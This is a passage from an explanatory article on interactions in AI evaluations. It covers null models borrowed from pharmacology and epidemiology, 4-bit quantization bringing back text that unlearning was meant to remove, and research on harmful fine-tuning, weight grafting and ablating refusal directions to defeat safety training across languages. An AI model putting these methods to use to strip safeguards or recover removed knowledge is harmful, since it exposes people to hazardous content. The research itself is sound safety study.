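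When each factor raises the rate by itself, the interaction is a crossover only if the combined rate is lower than the larger of the two separate rates, here 15%. If the combined rate is higher, even 60%, the interaction is removable. Two harmful factors that together do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects never produce a crossover. The result for Arabic at 4 bits is therefore removable in principle, while the average in Gungor and colleagues is a crossover.

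Crossovers seem to be uncommon, but they can matter a lot. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) gives an example from a large British study of women. One type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a 33% lower risk in obese women. An average over all women would have hidden both results.

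The same review warns against removing an interaction by using a scale that is hard to interpret. Taking the cube root of an outcome might make two effects add up, but unless the outcome is a volume, few people could explain what the new numbers mean. Similarly, a researcher who chose a scale that removed the interaction from a combined rate of 60% would have to explain why a rise from 15% to 60% represents the same underlying change as a rise from 5% to 10%.

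### The smallest effect in a 2×2 table

*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extends Loftus's argument to main effects. A 2×2 table yields two main effects and one interaction, and the paper proves that a change of scale can always remove the smallest of the three. To compare their sizes fairly, the reader has to halve the interaction, as Yates did. The invented table then has effects of 12.5 points for language, 7.5 for quantization and 2.5 for the interaction, so a new scale could remove the interaction. With 12% in the fourth cell, the effects are 6, 1 and −4, so a new scale could instead remove the main effect of quantization.

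They also show that a perfectly accurate measurement does not solve the problem. In their example, registering early for a race adds two training runs a week and running with a friend adds one. These effects add up, so people train two, three, four or five times a week. But each extra run helps less than the one before, so their race times are 30, 25, 23 and 22 minutes. Having a friend saves five minutes for people who register late and only one for those who register early. This interaction comes from an intermediate step that nobody measured.

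Two factors could both weaken one internal signal that triggers a language model's refusals. The researcher would then see an interaction in the refusal rate even though the factors had additive effects on the signal. Finding and measuring the signal would explain the result better than testing more combinations.

One of their remedies is to choose levels that would produce a crossover if the hypothesis is correct. Kaya's small Llama model refused more jailbreaks after 4-bit compression in English. If the same compression made it refuse fewer in Bengali, no change of scale could remove the interaction. Another is to repeat the experiment with a different measure of the same outcome, since two measures are unlikely to distort the results in the same way.

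Researchers generally do not learn that a change of scale can remove some interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues found no mention of this in 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks for psychologists. They also showed graphs from imaginary experiments to 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, including 19 professors, and asked whether they agreed with a conclusion about the underlying mental process. Only four correctly recognized the removable interaction.

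The published literature had the same weakness. In the 88 articles that the journal *Psychology and Aging* published in 2008, Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 statistically significant 2×2 interactions. Four were crossovers, 20 were removable, and 42 were borderline, meaning that one factor appeared to have no effect at one level of the other. A borderline interaction is unremovable only if that effect is exactly zero, which an experiment can rarely establish. A zero effect is especially doubtful when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, and judges alone can cause such rates. The articles did not report enough statistics to classify nearly half of the 66 interactions with certainty.

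The respondents came from one university department and one seminar, so the figure of four in 100 is only a rough estimate for psychologists and may not apply to AI researchers. But a paper that calls two factors "synergistic" without naming a null model has the same gap.

### What drug researchers learned

Pharmacologists have argued about null models for a century, because they need to know whether two drugs together have a larger effect than expected from each drug alone. Lederer, Dijkstra and Heskes (2019), in *Additive Dose Response Models*, explain the two rules that have lasted. One of them, Bliss independence, dates from 1939 and assumes that the drugs act at separate sites. If one drug leaves 60% of cells alive and the other leaves 50%, the combination is expected to leave 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% alive. This is the independent-action rule from the table above, with the untreated survival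 rate set at 100%.

Loewe additivity is about a decade older and compares doses. Suppose 4 mg of drug A or 10 mg of drug B kills half the cells. Then 2 mg of A with 5 mg of B, half of each dose, should also kill half. In general, if x and y are the doses in the mixture, and X and Y are the doses that would each achieve the same effect alone, the rule is x/X + y/Y = 1.

Bliss's rule can make a drug appear to interact with itself, which Loewe's rule never does. Suppose a drug kills 10% of cells at one dose and 60% at twice that dose. If a researcher splits the double dose into two equal halves and tests them as if they were different drugs, Bliss independence predicts that 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of cells will die, but 60% do. The drug appears to be strongly synergistic with itself because its effect rises steeply with the dose.

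Researchers can make the same mistake with robustness factors that do similar damage, such as quantization and pruning, which compresses a model by deleting some of its weights. If a model tolerates a little damage to its weights and then fails abruptly, combining the two methods will look like synergy under independent action even if they are interchangeable. Loewe's rule would be a fairer test, but it needs results at several strengths of each factor. Researchers can get these by varying the number of bits or fine-tuning steps, but they cannot apply a language such as Korean at different strengths.

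Cancer drug combinations can work well without any synergy. In *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability without Drug Additivity*, Palmer and Sorger (2017) found that differences between patients and independent action of the drugs were enough to explain why many approved combinations outperform single drugs. A drug that fails in one patient may succeed in another, so giving two drugs improves each patient's chance of receiving one that works, and the average result improves even if no patient benefits from both.

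*Computationally predicting clinical drug combination efficacy with cancer cell line screens* (Ling and Huang, 2020) predicts the effect of a drug combination by assuming that each patient benefits only from the single most effective drug in it. For more than 5,000 combinations tested on cancer cells, the correlation between predicted and measured results was 0.93. In more than 84% of 26 trials of initial treatments, the method also correctly predicted whether the combination would produce a statistically significant improvement. According to *Lessons learned from 20 years of preclinical testing in pediatric cancers*, successful treatments based on well-documented synergy are rare, although many teams still search for them.

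A patient in a trial normally receives one treatment or the other, but in an AI evaluation, a researcher can send the same harmful request to all four cells and see which requests the model answers only when both factors are present. In the invented example, if neither factor makes the model refuse a request it would otherwise answer, the separate factors can account for at most 20 of the 100 requests. The model answered 25 in the combined cell, so at least five required both factors. Additive measures can sometimes reveal such cases, and *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) lists this as one reason to use them.

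Even this does not prove that one factor changes how the other works. In the threshold account, translation and quantization each give every request a fixed push. Quantization releases the five requests closest to the threshold, translation releases those five and the next five, and both together release another ten. Those last ten needed both factors, even though neither factor changed the size of the other's push. If this account is right, translation should also release every request that quantization releases. If the two groups barely overlap, the account is wrong. Chat models often vary their answers to the same prompt, so the researcher would need to repeat each request several times before classifying it.

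### What ecologists found when they compared the rules

Dey and Koops tested five null models against 121 experiments in which researchers had measured the deaths of animals or plants with no added stressor, with each of two stressors, and with both. The models were addition, independent action, the stronger stressor alone, Loewe's rule (which they call concentration addition), and stressor addition, in which each individual can tolerate a limited total amount of stress.

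The rules' predictions often differed widely. In one illustration, for two stressors that separately kill 30% and 11% of a population, the predicted combined mortality ranged from 30% (the stronger stressor alone) to 78% (stressor addition). In the 121 experiments, 54% of the results fell within the range of the five predictions, 24% were above it and 22% were below it. Only 29% were within five percentage points of simple addition.

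None of the rules predicted the results well. Simple addition underestimated deaths by 8 points on average, and stressor addition overestimated them by 5.7. The errors for individual experiments had standard deviations of 31 to 36 points under every rule. Dey and Koops recommend reporting the whole range of predictions, which is more likely to contain the true result than any single prediction is to match it. However, a wide range excludes very little. They also point out that stressors can interact and still produce a result inside the range, so such a result does not show that the factors are independent.

 

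An AI evaluation should include a rule in the range only if the causal structure the rule assumes could apply to the factors being combined. For example, the multiplicative rule belongs there only if there is reason to expect safeguards that act in series.

Researchers can also choose a null model without noticing, through the analysis they run in their statistical software. Analyzing raw rates tests the additive rule, analyzing their logarithms tests the multiplicative rule, and logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, tests the log-odds rule. Pimentel and colleagues cite a review that found about a third of a set of marine studies had used logarithms but discussed their interactions as if they had tested the additive rule.

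They propose that the researcher choose a null model for scientific reasons and, separately, a statistical model that fits the data. The researcher then uses the fitted model to estimate a rate for each of the four cells and compares these rates using the null model, with a margin of error. A team can therefore use logistic regression and still test whether the effects add up in percentage points.

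### One curve for many cells

Geneticists call an interaction between mutations epistasis. They find many such interactions, because even a small protein has thousands of possible pairs of mutations, but many of them can have a common cause. Suppose that each mutation makes a protein slightly less stable and that these losses add up. A stable protein can keep its shape after one loss, but a second may make it unfold. The two mutations then interact strongly in their effect on how well the protein works, even though their effects on stability are additive.

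Geneticists call this pattern global epistasis. A single curve relating the hidden quantity, such as stability, to the measured one can account for many apparent interactions. The interactions that remain after fitting the curve are called specific epistasis. These may come from two mutations that physically touch, and they are the ones worth explaining individually.

The approach suits a large crossed evaluation better than a small one. In a 2×2 table, some curve will account for any removable interaction, so fitting one tests nothing. In a grid of nine languages and four precisions, the same curve has to fit all 36 cells. If it does, the results support one finding about how refusals respond to pressure, rather than dozens of findings about particular languages. If a few cells are far from the curve, they are good candidates for closer study.

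Loftus describes a test, called double cancellation, for whether any such curve can exist. It needs at least three levels of each factor, here rows p, q and r and columns a, b and c. Suppose that on some hidden scale each cell is the sum of a row value and a column value. If cell rb is higher than qc, then r + b > q + c. If qa is higher than pb, then q + a > p + b. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling b and q leaves r + a > p + c, so cell ra must be higher than pc.

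In one of Loftus's examples, rb (0.70) exceeds qc (0.65) and qa (0.45) exceeds pb (0.35), so both conditions hold. But ra (0.50) is less than pc (0.55), which contradicts the conclusion. No change of scale can make these effects additive, even though neither factor reverses direction. A larger grid can therefore reveal interactions that rescaling cannot remove and that a 2×2 table would miss. With real data, the researcher would also have to show that the differences are too large to be noise.

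### When the scale matters in itself

Loftus's objection applies when a rate is used to measure something hidden, such as memory, but sometimes the rate itself matters. Berrington de González and Cox note that differences in probability translate directly into numbers of people at risk, which makes them useful for public health whatever the underlying biology. They also warn that a researcher who accepted only crossover interactions as real would miss other important ones.

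VanderWeele and Knol give an example in which a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The drug multiplies the rate by 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. But giving 100 doses to the first group would cure three extra people, while giving them to the second would cure six, so anyone deciding who should receive the drug needs the difference in cure rates rather than the ratio.

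The invented table can illustrate a similar decision. Suppose a company can afford to run the full-precision model for only one of its two languages, and it receives equal numbers of harmful requests in each. Quantization raises the harmful rate from 5% to 10% in English and from 15% to 25% in the second language. The company should use full precision for the second language, where it would prevent ten harmful answers per 100 requests, compared with five in English. This is true even though quantization doubles the rate in English and multiplies it by only 1.67 in the second language. The choice would be the same whether or not a change of scale could remove the interaction.

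Real data can produce the same conflict. In a study that VanderWeele and Knol reanalyse, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The combined risk is about three percentage points higher than addition predicts, but only 0.78 times what multiplication predicts. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, even though asbestos multiplies the risk by a larger factor for non-smokers.

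Researchers are advised to report interactions on both the additive and log-odds scales, but few do. In a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, 61% assessed some form of interaction, but only one study reported an additive measure. Most of the studies used logistic regression, which gives the log-odds measure automatically.

Effects measured in percentage points are less reliable for predicting what will happen under new conditions. Rohrer and Arslan (*Issues With Interactions*, 2021) simulate a company whose mentoring programme reduces resignations from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among staff on site during a pandemic. The programme prevents more resignations on site, so the company should offer it there for now. But its effect in log-odds is larger for remote staff. If the high resignation rate on site is temporary, and the effect on staff's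 underlying wish to leave carries over, the company may do better later by mentoring remote staff.

A developer faces this problem when predicting how quantization will affect an untested language. Suppose the full-precision model gives harmful answers to 40% of requests in that language, and the only other evidence is that quantization raised the rate in English from 5% to 10%. The additive rule predicts 45% after quantization, independent action 43.2%, the log-odds rule 58.5% and the multiplicative rule 80%. These predictions differ enough that a modest experiment could rule some out, and the developer could then test a remaining rule on the next language.

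## Explaining an interaction: quantization that undoes unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as the text of a copyrighted book. Developers use it because retraining the model without the book would cost far more. They usually test the unlearned model at full precision, but many users run a quantized copy. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) crossed unlearning with quantization and found that 4-bit quantization brought back much of the knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove. They also proposed a mechanism whose predictions other researchers can check.

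### The experiment

The study used two datasets from MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning. In the News data, the texts to forget and the texts to keep are both BBC articles. In the Books data, the model has to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it learned from a fan wiki about them. For each dataset, MUSE provides an original 7-billion-parameter model trained on both sets of texts and a comparison model trained without the texts to forget.

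Zhang's team tried six unlearning methods. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, which makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. Negative preference optimization also makes the text less likely, by treating it as an example of a bad answer, but keeps the model closer to its original state. Models trained with either method alone scored zero on questions about the material they were supposed to keep. The other four methods combine one of these two with one of two constraints that limit the damage. One constraint continues ordinary training on the texts to keep. The other is a prediction penalty, which penalizes the model when its predictions on those texts differ from the original model's.

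The team then quantized every model to 8 and 4 bits. To measure verbatim memory, they gave a model the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text. They also scored its answers to questions about the text. Both scores run from 0 to 100. These are the verbatim scores for the Harry Potter novels:

| Verbatim memory of the novels | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
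|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Preference optimization, continued training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Preference optimization, prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Quantizing from full precision to 4 bits lowered the original model's score by 14.5 points, but raised the score of the model trained with gradient ascent and the prediction penalty by 62.6 points. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 62.6 − (−14.5) = 77.1 points. It is a crossover because quantization moved the two scores in opposite directions. The same reversal appears in all 16 comparisons, which cover four constrained methods, two datasets and two scores.

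The choice of null model hardly matters here, because the observed combined score of 75.6 is far above what either rule predicts. The additive rule predicts 13.0 + 85.3 − 99.8 = −1.5, which is impossible, and the multiplicative rule predicts 11.1. Any other rule that assumes quantization lowers the unlearned model's score, as it lowers the original's, will also predict less than 13.0.

Zhang and colleagues report that, averaged over the constrained methods, the models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The second figure depends on the baseline. They appear to have divided each 4-bit model's score by the score of the quantized original, which never went through unlearning, as the paper does in its main example (75.6/85.3 = 89%). Averaging the 16 scores this way gives about 86%, while dividing by the score of the full-precision original, the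 model the developer started from, gives about 62%.

Neither calculation accounts for what a model could answer without having seen the text. The comparison model scored 28.9 on questions about the novels, about half of the original model's 59.4, so a perfect unlearning method would appear to keep about half of the knowledge. This problem affects the verbatim scores much less, because the comparison model scored only 14.3 on that measure.

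### Why rounding could bring the text back

N-bit quantization replaces each weight w in a block with the nearest multiple of a step, Δ:

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ)

Here max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the block. Suppose it is 0.8 and unlearning moves another weight in the block from 0.320 to 0.323.

- At 4 bits, Δ = 0.8/8 = 0.1. The old weight is 3.2 steps and the new one is 3.23 steps. Both round to 3 steps, or 0.3.
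- At 8 bits, Δ = 0.8/128 = 0.00625. The old weight is 51.2 steps and the new one is 51.68 steps. They round to 51 and 52 steps, or 0.31875 and 0.325.

The update survives at 8 bits and vanishes at 4.

Unlearning tends to change a model's weights only slightly. The learning rate sets how far training moves the weights at each step. Zhang's team used a rate of 0.00001, while Meta's original training of Llama 3 8B peaked at 0.0003. The constraints on the unlearned model keep its weights even closer to their original values. If nearly all the weights round to the same 4-bit values as the original weights, the 4-bit unlearned model is nearly identical to the 4-bit original, which still retains most of the text.

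The paper describes this as a threshold that each weight change must exceed, which is slightly too strict. At 4 bits, a weight that moves by only 0.002, from 0.349 to 0.351, crosses a rounding boundary. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, an update of size d < Δ has a d/Δ chance of crossing one. For an update of 0.003, the chance is 3% at 4 bits and 48% at 8 bits. Recovery should therefore depend on the size of the updates relative to Δ.

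### Checking the account against the results

If the account is right, quantization should restore more than the forgotten text. It should bring the whole model close to the quantized original, and so repair anything that unlearning damaged by accident. The News results for preference optimization with the prediction penalty fit this very well:

| News data | Unlearned, full precision | Unlearned, 4-bit | Original, 4-bit |
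|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memory of articles to forget | 16.6 | 34.1 | 34.2 |
| Questions about articles to forget | 36.6 | 53.7 | 54.4 |
| Questions about articles to keep | 33.3 | 48.8 | 48.2 |

Quantization lowered the original model's score on the articles that unlearning was meant to preserve from 55.2 to 48.2, but it raised the unlearned model's score on them by more than 15 points. General damage to the weights would be unlikely to improve a model's knowledge, so the increase supports the idea that rounding cancels the unlearning updates.

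The result for gradient ascent with continued training on the Books data fits the explanation least well. The verbatim score was 17.9 after 4-bit quantization, compared with 85.3 for the quantized original model. This would be consistent with the explanation if that method had moved the weights further than the others, but checking that would require measuring the movement.

The 8-bit results also fit. The step at 8 bits is one sixteenth of the step at 4 bits, which should let far more updates survive. All the 8-bit scores in the Books table are within one point of the full-precision scores. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because almost any explanation in which quantization disturbs a fragile change would predict less disturbance at 8 bits. Two more elaborate 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, gave nearly the same results as simple rounding on the News data. They round more carefully, but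 are also designed to stay close to the original weights.

The account also suggests making the updates larger. Zhang's team raised the learning rate tenfold and restricted the updates to the parts of the network most relevant to the unwanted text. These changes lowered the verbatim score on the Books data after 4-bit quantization from 75.6 to 16.4 for gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, and from 66.0 to zero for preference optimization with continued training. Quantization now made almost no difference to either score.

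However, the remedy changed several things at once. Besides raising the learning rate and adding the restriction, the team retuned the constraint's strength, from 2 to 20 in the first of those two cases. They tested the higher learning rate without the restriction only at full precision, where it left three of the four models with almost no knowledge of the material they were meant to keep. The remedy was also less effective on the question scores. The 4-bit model produced by preference optimization and the prediction penalty scored 36.9 on questions about the novels with the remedy and 34.2 without it.

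A cleaner test would keep one unlearning method, vary only the learning rate, measure how far the weights move in each run, and quantize each model at several precisions. If the ratio of update size to Δ determines the amount of recovery, plotting recovery against that ratio should put all the quantized models on roughly one curve.

### A grid of 417 combinations

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) had already tested unlearning followed by quantization in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*. Their study covered 417 combinations of compression, unlearning and knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model. They ran most of them on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tried each pair in both orders. They measured unlearning with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity, on which guessing scores 25%.

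They found that compression often hindered editing and unlearning, that the order of the steps could matter a lot, and that a general knowledge test did not detect either problem. But when 4-bit quantization followed unlearning, the knowledge did not come back. One unlearning method, RMU, disrupts a model's internal activations on the topics it should forget. It cut the WMDP score from 58% to 29%, and quantization left it at 27% or 29%, depending on the technique. Gradient ascent with continued training on other text scored 26% before quantization and 24% after. In that case the general knowledge score also fell, from 52% to about a third, so the quantized model may have been too damaged to answer.

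When Zhang's team applied RMU to the Books data, quantization raised the verbatim score from 14.2 to 50.5. The two studies used different models and texts, and Kolbeinsson's team tested with four-option questions rather than verbatim recall. Kolbeinsson's team also used a learning rate for gradient ascent five times as high as Zhang's, which should help forgetting survive quantization if the rounding account is correct. Determining whether update size explains the disagreement would require measuring the weight changes in both studies.

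Zhang and colleagues say the conclusions differ because the earlier study neglected whether the models stayed useful. This seems unfair, since two of the earlier study's three unlearning methods included a term to preserve other knowledge, and the earlier team tested general knowledge in every combination.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest that compression may change how models encode knowledge, but they leave the mechanism open. Rounding could explain some of their order effects more specifically. When they compressed a model first, they generally had to unpack its weights, change them and compress the model again. Unpacked weights sit exactly on multiples of Δ, halfway between two rounding boundaries. If the second compression uses the same steps, it will erase every update smaller than Δ/2. Compressing first should therefore be worse than compressing last, mainly at low precision.

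The GPTQ results follow this pattern. At 4 bits, the WMDP score with RMU was 45% when compression came first and 27% when it came last. At 8 bits, the two orders gave 28% and 29%. For factual edits made by fine-tuning, the success rate at 4 bits was 44% with compression first and 79% with compression last. At 8 bits, it was 99% in either order.

AWQ does not follow it. At 4 bits, compressing first with AWQ gave a WMDP score of 27% and an edit success rate of 99%, both slightly better than in the reverse order. The edits' survival is also hard to explain. The team made them in only 25 steps, at the same learning rate that Zhang's team used for unlearning, yet 95% survived 4-bit AWQ. This may be because the edits also changed the model's output layer, which quantization tools often leave at higher precision.

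The grid did less to prepare for the later discovery than its size might suggest. It drew attention to the order of operations and came with reusable code. But anyone who checked its results for unlearning followed by quantization would have concluded that the unlearning survived. The later argument depended on comparing the size of the weight updates with the rounding step, and the grid contained only scores.

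### Later measurements and a rival explanation

In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured the weights after gradient ascent with continued training on the News data and found that 83% had not changed. The average change was about 0.00003, while the 4-bit quantization step was 0.268. More than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as in the original model, as they must if this explanation is correct.

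At 8 bits, however, about 99% of the weights also rounded to the same value, and Zhang's team had found that forgetting persists at that precision. The remaining 1% must be enough to keep the text forgotten, so a count of matching weights cannot predict whether it will return.

Part of the answer may be that any weight crossing a boundary moves by a full step, far more than unlearning moved it. Under the even-spread assumption, these few large jumps make up on average for the small updates that vanish. At 4 bits, the jumps are sixteen times as large but only one sixteenth as common, so what remains of the update may be too noisy to work. The exact percentages also depend on the quantizer. Mishra and Mehreen calculated one step size for the whole model or for each weight matrix. Quantizers that calculate one for each small block usually have smaller steps and should preserve more of the updates.

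Mishra and Mehreen also propose training the unlearned model until its outputs on the unwanted text differ from the original's by a set margin, but their results do not support this remedy. In the versions that removed all verbatim memory at full precision, 4-bit quantization brought the score back to between 24 and 33, compared with 24 without the remedy and 36 for the quantized original. The version they recommend had forgotten much less, scoring 26 at full precision and 35 at 4 bits. The remedy probably fails because the margin applies to the model's outputs, whereas rounding acts on its weights. Thousands of tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in output and still vanish individually when rounded.

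Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, explain the recovery differently. They treat training as a search for low ground in a landscape where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss, which measures how far the model is from its training goal. In their plots, unlearning leaves the model in a narrow, steep valley. Rounding the weights pushes it out, and the forgotten text returns. The landscape for the material the model should keep is much flatter, so rounding should do less harm there.

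The two explanations predict different effects from random noise. Suppose a researcher adds noise to the unlearned weights, equal in size to the rounding error but unrelated to the rounding grid. If the model sits in a narrow valley, the forgotten text should return. If the cause is that weights round back to their old values, the noise should damage the model without moving it toward the quantized original. The News results above favour the rounding explanation, because the quantized model regained knowledge of the articles it was meant to keep, and a push in an arbitrary direction would probably not do that. But the valley explanation fits the 8-bit measurements better, because forgetting can depend on 1% of the weights if a few matter far more than the rest.

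The remedy in Wang and colleagues fits either explanation, since it may have widened the valley or pushed the important weights across rounding boundaries. During unlearning, they round the most sensitive weights as the later quantization will, so training has to find weights that still work after rounding. This reduced the 4-bit verbatim score on the Books data from 75.6 to 6.2 with gradient ascent and the prediction penalty, and from 70.9 to 19.0 with preference optimization. Disturbing about 0.1% of the parameters was enough to achieve this.

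Another approach changes fewer weights. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) expect a model to store facts in its feed-forward weights, so they update only some of those weights, in a small group of layers. They report no evident recovery at 4 or 8 bits. If fewer weights have to produce the same change in behavior, each may have to move further, which would fit the rounding account. But RMU also restricts its changes to selected layers, and quantization still undid much of its effect on the Books data.

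### What made this pair worth crossing

Unlearning and quantization change the same weights, and researchers can measure the size of both changes. This let Zhang and colleagues predict the direction of the interaction, the precision at which it should appear and what should prevent it. By contrast, AQUA-LLM suggests that quantization acts as regularization but does not predict how strong the effect should be at 4 bits or whether it should disappear at 8.

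Two interventions can act on the same part of a model without interacting. Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied RMU and a fact-editing method to different layers, and then to overlapping ones. The order in which they applied the two methods made almost no difference in either case. They attribute this to the methods being precise enough to change unrelated pieces of knowledge separately, even in the same layers. Quantization is not precise in this way, because it rounds weights regardless of what they contribute.

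The informative part of the experiment was also small, needing only six cells for one unlearning method, with the original and unlearned models each tested at three precisions. The quantized original is the easiest to leave out, because nobody doubts that it retains the novels. Without it, the team would still have seen quantization raise the unlearned model's verbatim score from 13.0 to 75.6, but not that quantization lowers the same score in the original model. They also couldn't have told that the unlearned model was approaching the quantized original on other measures.

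A company that publishes an open model after unlearning text, perhaps because of a copyright complaint, would need to know about the recovery even if nobody could explain it, because anyone who downloads the model can quantize it. The explanation lets the company check for the problem before generating any answers, by rounding the weights from before and after unlearning and comparing them. If almost none differ at 4 bits, it should expect the text to return. If 1% differ, as at 8 bits in the QUAIL measurements, it will still have to test the quantized model.

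## Explaining an interaction: language with fine-tuning or quantization

Unlike unlearning and quantization, prompt language changes none of a model's weights. To explain why fine-tuning or quantization does more damage in one language than in another, researchers have to find what each language relies on inside the model and show that the intervention alters it. Several teams have tried, and so far they have been better at explaining why damage spreads between languages than why it differs between them.

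### Harmful training in one language

Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Qwen-2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, all in a single language. They then sent each model harmful requests in nine languages and counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed. The first two rows below show Qwen's rates of harmful answers before and after training on English examples. The last two rows come from their test to locate the damage in the model.

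| Harmful answers, Qwen-2 7B | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned on English | 50.8% | 50.2% | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| Original with shared weights replaced | 31.7% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| The same, after a second attack | 30.5% | 23.2% | 16.2% | 30.8% | 17.5% |

Fine-tuning raised the rate by 50.8 points in English and 31.0 in Bengali, an interaction of about −20 points. But the similarity between languages is more striking than the difference, since the training data contained no Bengali. In Llama, the rates for different languages ended up even closer together, with Italian rising from 1.0% to 58.4% and Bengali from 9.5% to 57.4%.

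To explain the spread, the team looked for the weights responsible. They gave each weight an importance score:

importance = |(weight after − weight before) × gradient|

The gradient measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the model's tendency to produce a given harmful answer. A weight therefore scores highly only if fine-tuning moved it and the movement affected that tendency. In an invented example, a weight that moved by 0.002 where the gradient is 5 scores 0.01, while one that moved by 0.02 where the gradient is 0.1 scores only 0.002. The team averaged the scores over many harmful examples and kept the top 20% of weights.

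The team then tested the selected weights by what it calls grafting, which meant replacing only those weights in the original, safe model with their fine-tuned values. This made the model about as unsafe in English as full fine-tuning did. Grafting the same number of weights, chosen by how much fine-tuning had changed them and without using the gradient, reduced safety less.

The scores depend on the language of the harmful examples, so the team could repeat the selection in other languages and compare the results. In the Qwen model trained on English, the weights selected with English examples overlapped 90.5% with those selected with Italian examples and 61.5% with those selected with Arabic ones. They overlapped 36.2% with weights selected using harmless instructions, and chance would give 20%. Grafting the weights that the languages had in common raised the rate of harmful answers in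 all five languages, as the third row of the table shows. Grafting the weights selected with harmless instructions left the model safe.

A test on a language outside the original set also supported this account. Poppi and colleagues copied the shared weights into a version of Llama 3.1 that other developers had adapted to Turkish, and harmful answers in Turkish rose from 2.9% to 19.4%.

In a further experiment, the team froze the shared weights so that training could not change them, then attacked the model again. The attack still worked, this time by changing a second set of weights that didn't overlap with the first. Grafting that set did about as much damage (the last row of the table). Changing the first set is therefore enough to weaken refusals in many languages, but it isn't necessary. The localization shows which weights the attack changed, but it doesn't show where the model stores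 its safety training.

The overlap also doesn't predict how much more harmful the answers will become in each language. When the team trained Qwen on Chinese examples, the model gave more harmful answers in English than in Chinese, although the weights selected with English examples only partly matched those selected with Chinese ones. In the Llama model trained on Hindi, the weights common to all five languages made up 57.0% of those selected, against a 50.8% overlap with the harmless comparison. The first figure is an overlap of five sets and the second an overlap of two, so the comparison is stricter than it looks. Shared weights account for the main effect of fine-tuning across languages, but the 20-point interaction between English and Bengali needs another explanation.

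### One refusal direction, different starting points

A model's internal activations are a second source of evidence. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless prompts. Removing each activation's component along this direction tends to stop the model from refusing, and adding the direction to the activations tends to make it refuse.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that a direction calculated from English prompts also controls refusals in 13 other languages. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. Removing any one of these directions made the models comply with roughly 90% or more of harmful requests in every language where they had refused reliably. This fits with the shared weights that Poppi and colleagues found, and with a small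 set of neurons described in *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026). Suppressing those neurons lowered safety across many less-resourced languages at once, and strengthening them improved it.

Even if languages share one refusal direction, models refuse less in some of them. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the activations for harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two clusters are compact and far apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. But poor separation on this measure can't be the whole explanation, because the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, where the score was 0.32, and only 3.5% in German, where it was 0.22.

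Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, offer a more precise explanation. They tested three models in 23 languages and found that the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in languages with the most web text to 43.9% in those with the least. They then scored every prompt by its position along a direction calculated from ten well-resourced languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, so the model still distinguished them. But in the least-resourced languages, harmful prompts scored lower overall, and fewer reached the range where the model refuses. Adding the direction restored many of the refusals, and these languages needed more of it.

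This is the threshold account of combined factors described earlier, with the score now measured inside the model. If fine-tuning lowered every prompt's score equally, it could push more of the harmful prompts below the threshold in a language where many were already close to it, without any damage specific to that language.

The account has gaps. Some prompts still got answers after Aziz and colleagues added the direction. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that when harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones, a model's ability to tell them apart does get worse in less-resourced languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in Sarvam-30B, a multilingual model, the refusal direction is at right angles to the direction that represents harm. A prompt's harmfulness score may therefore be a poor indicator of how close that model is to refusing.

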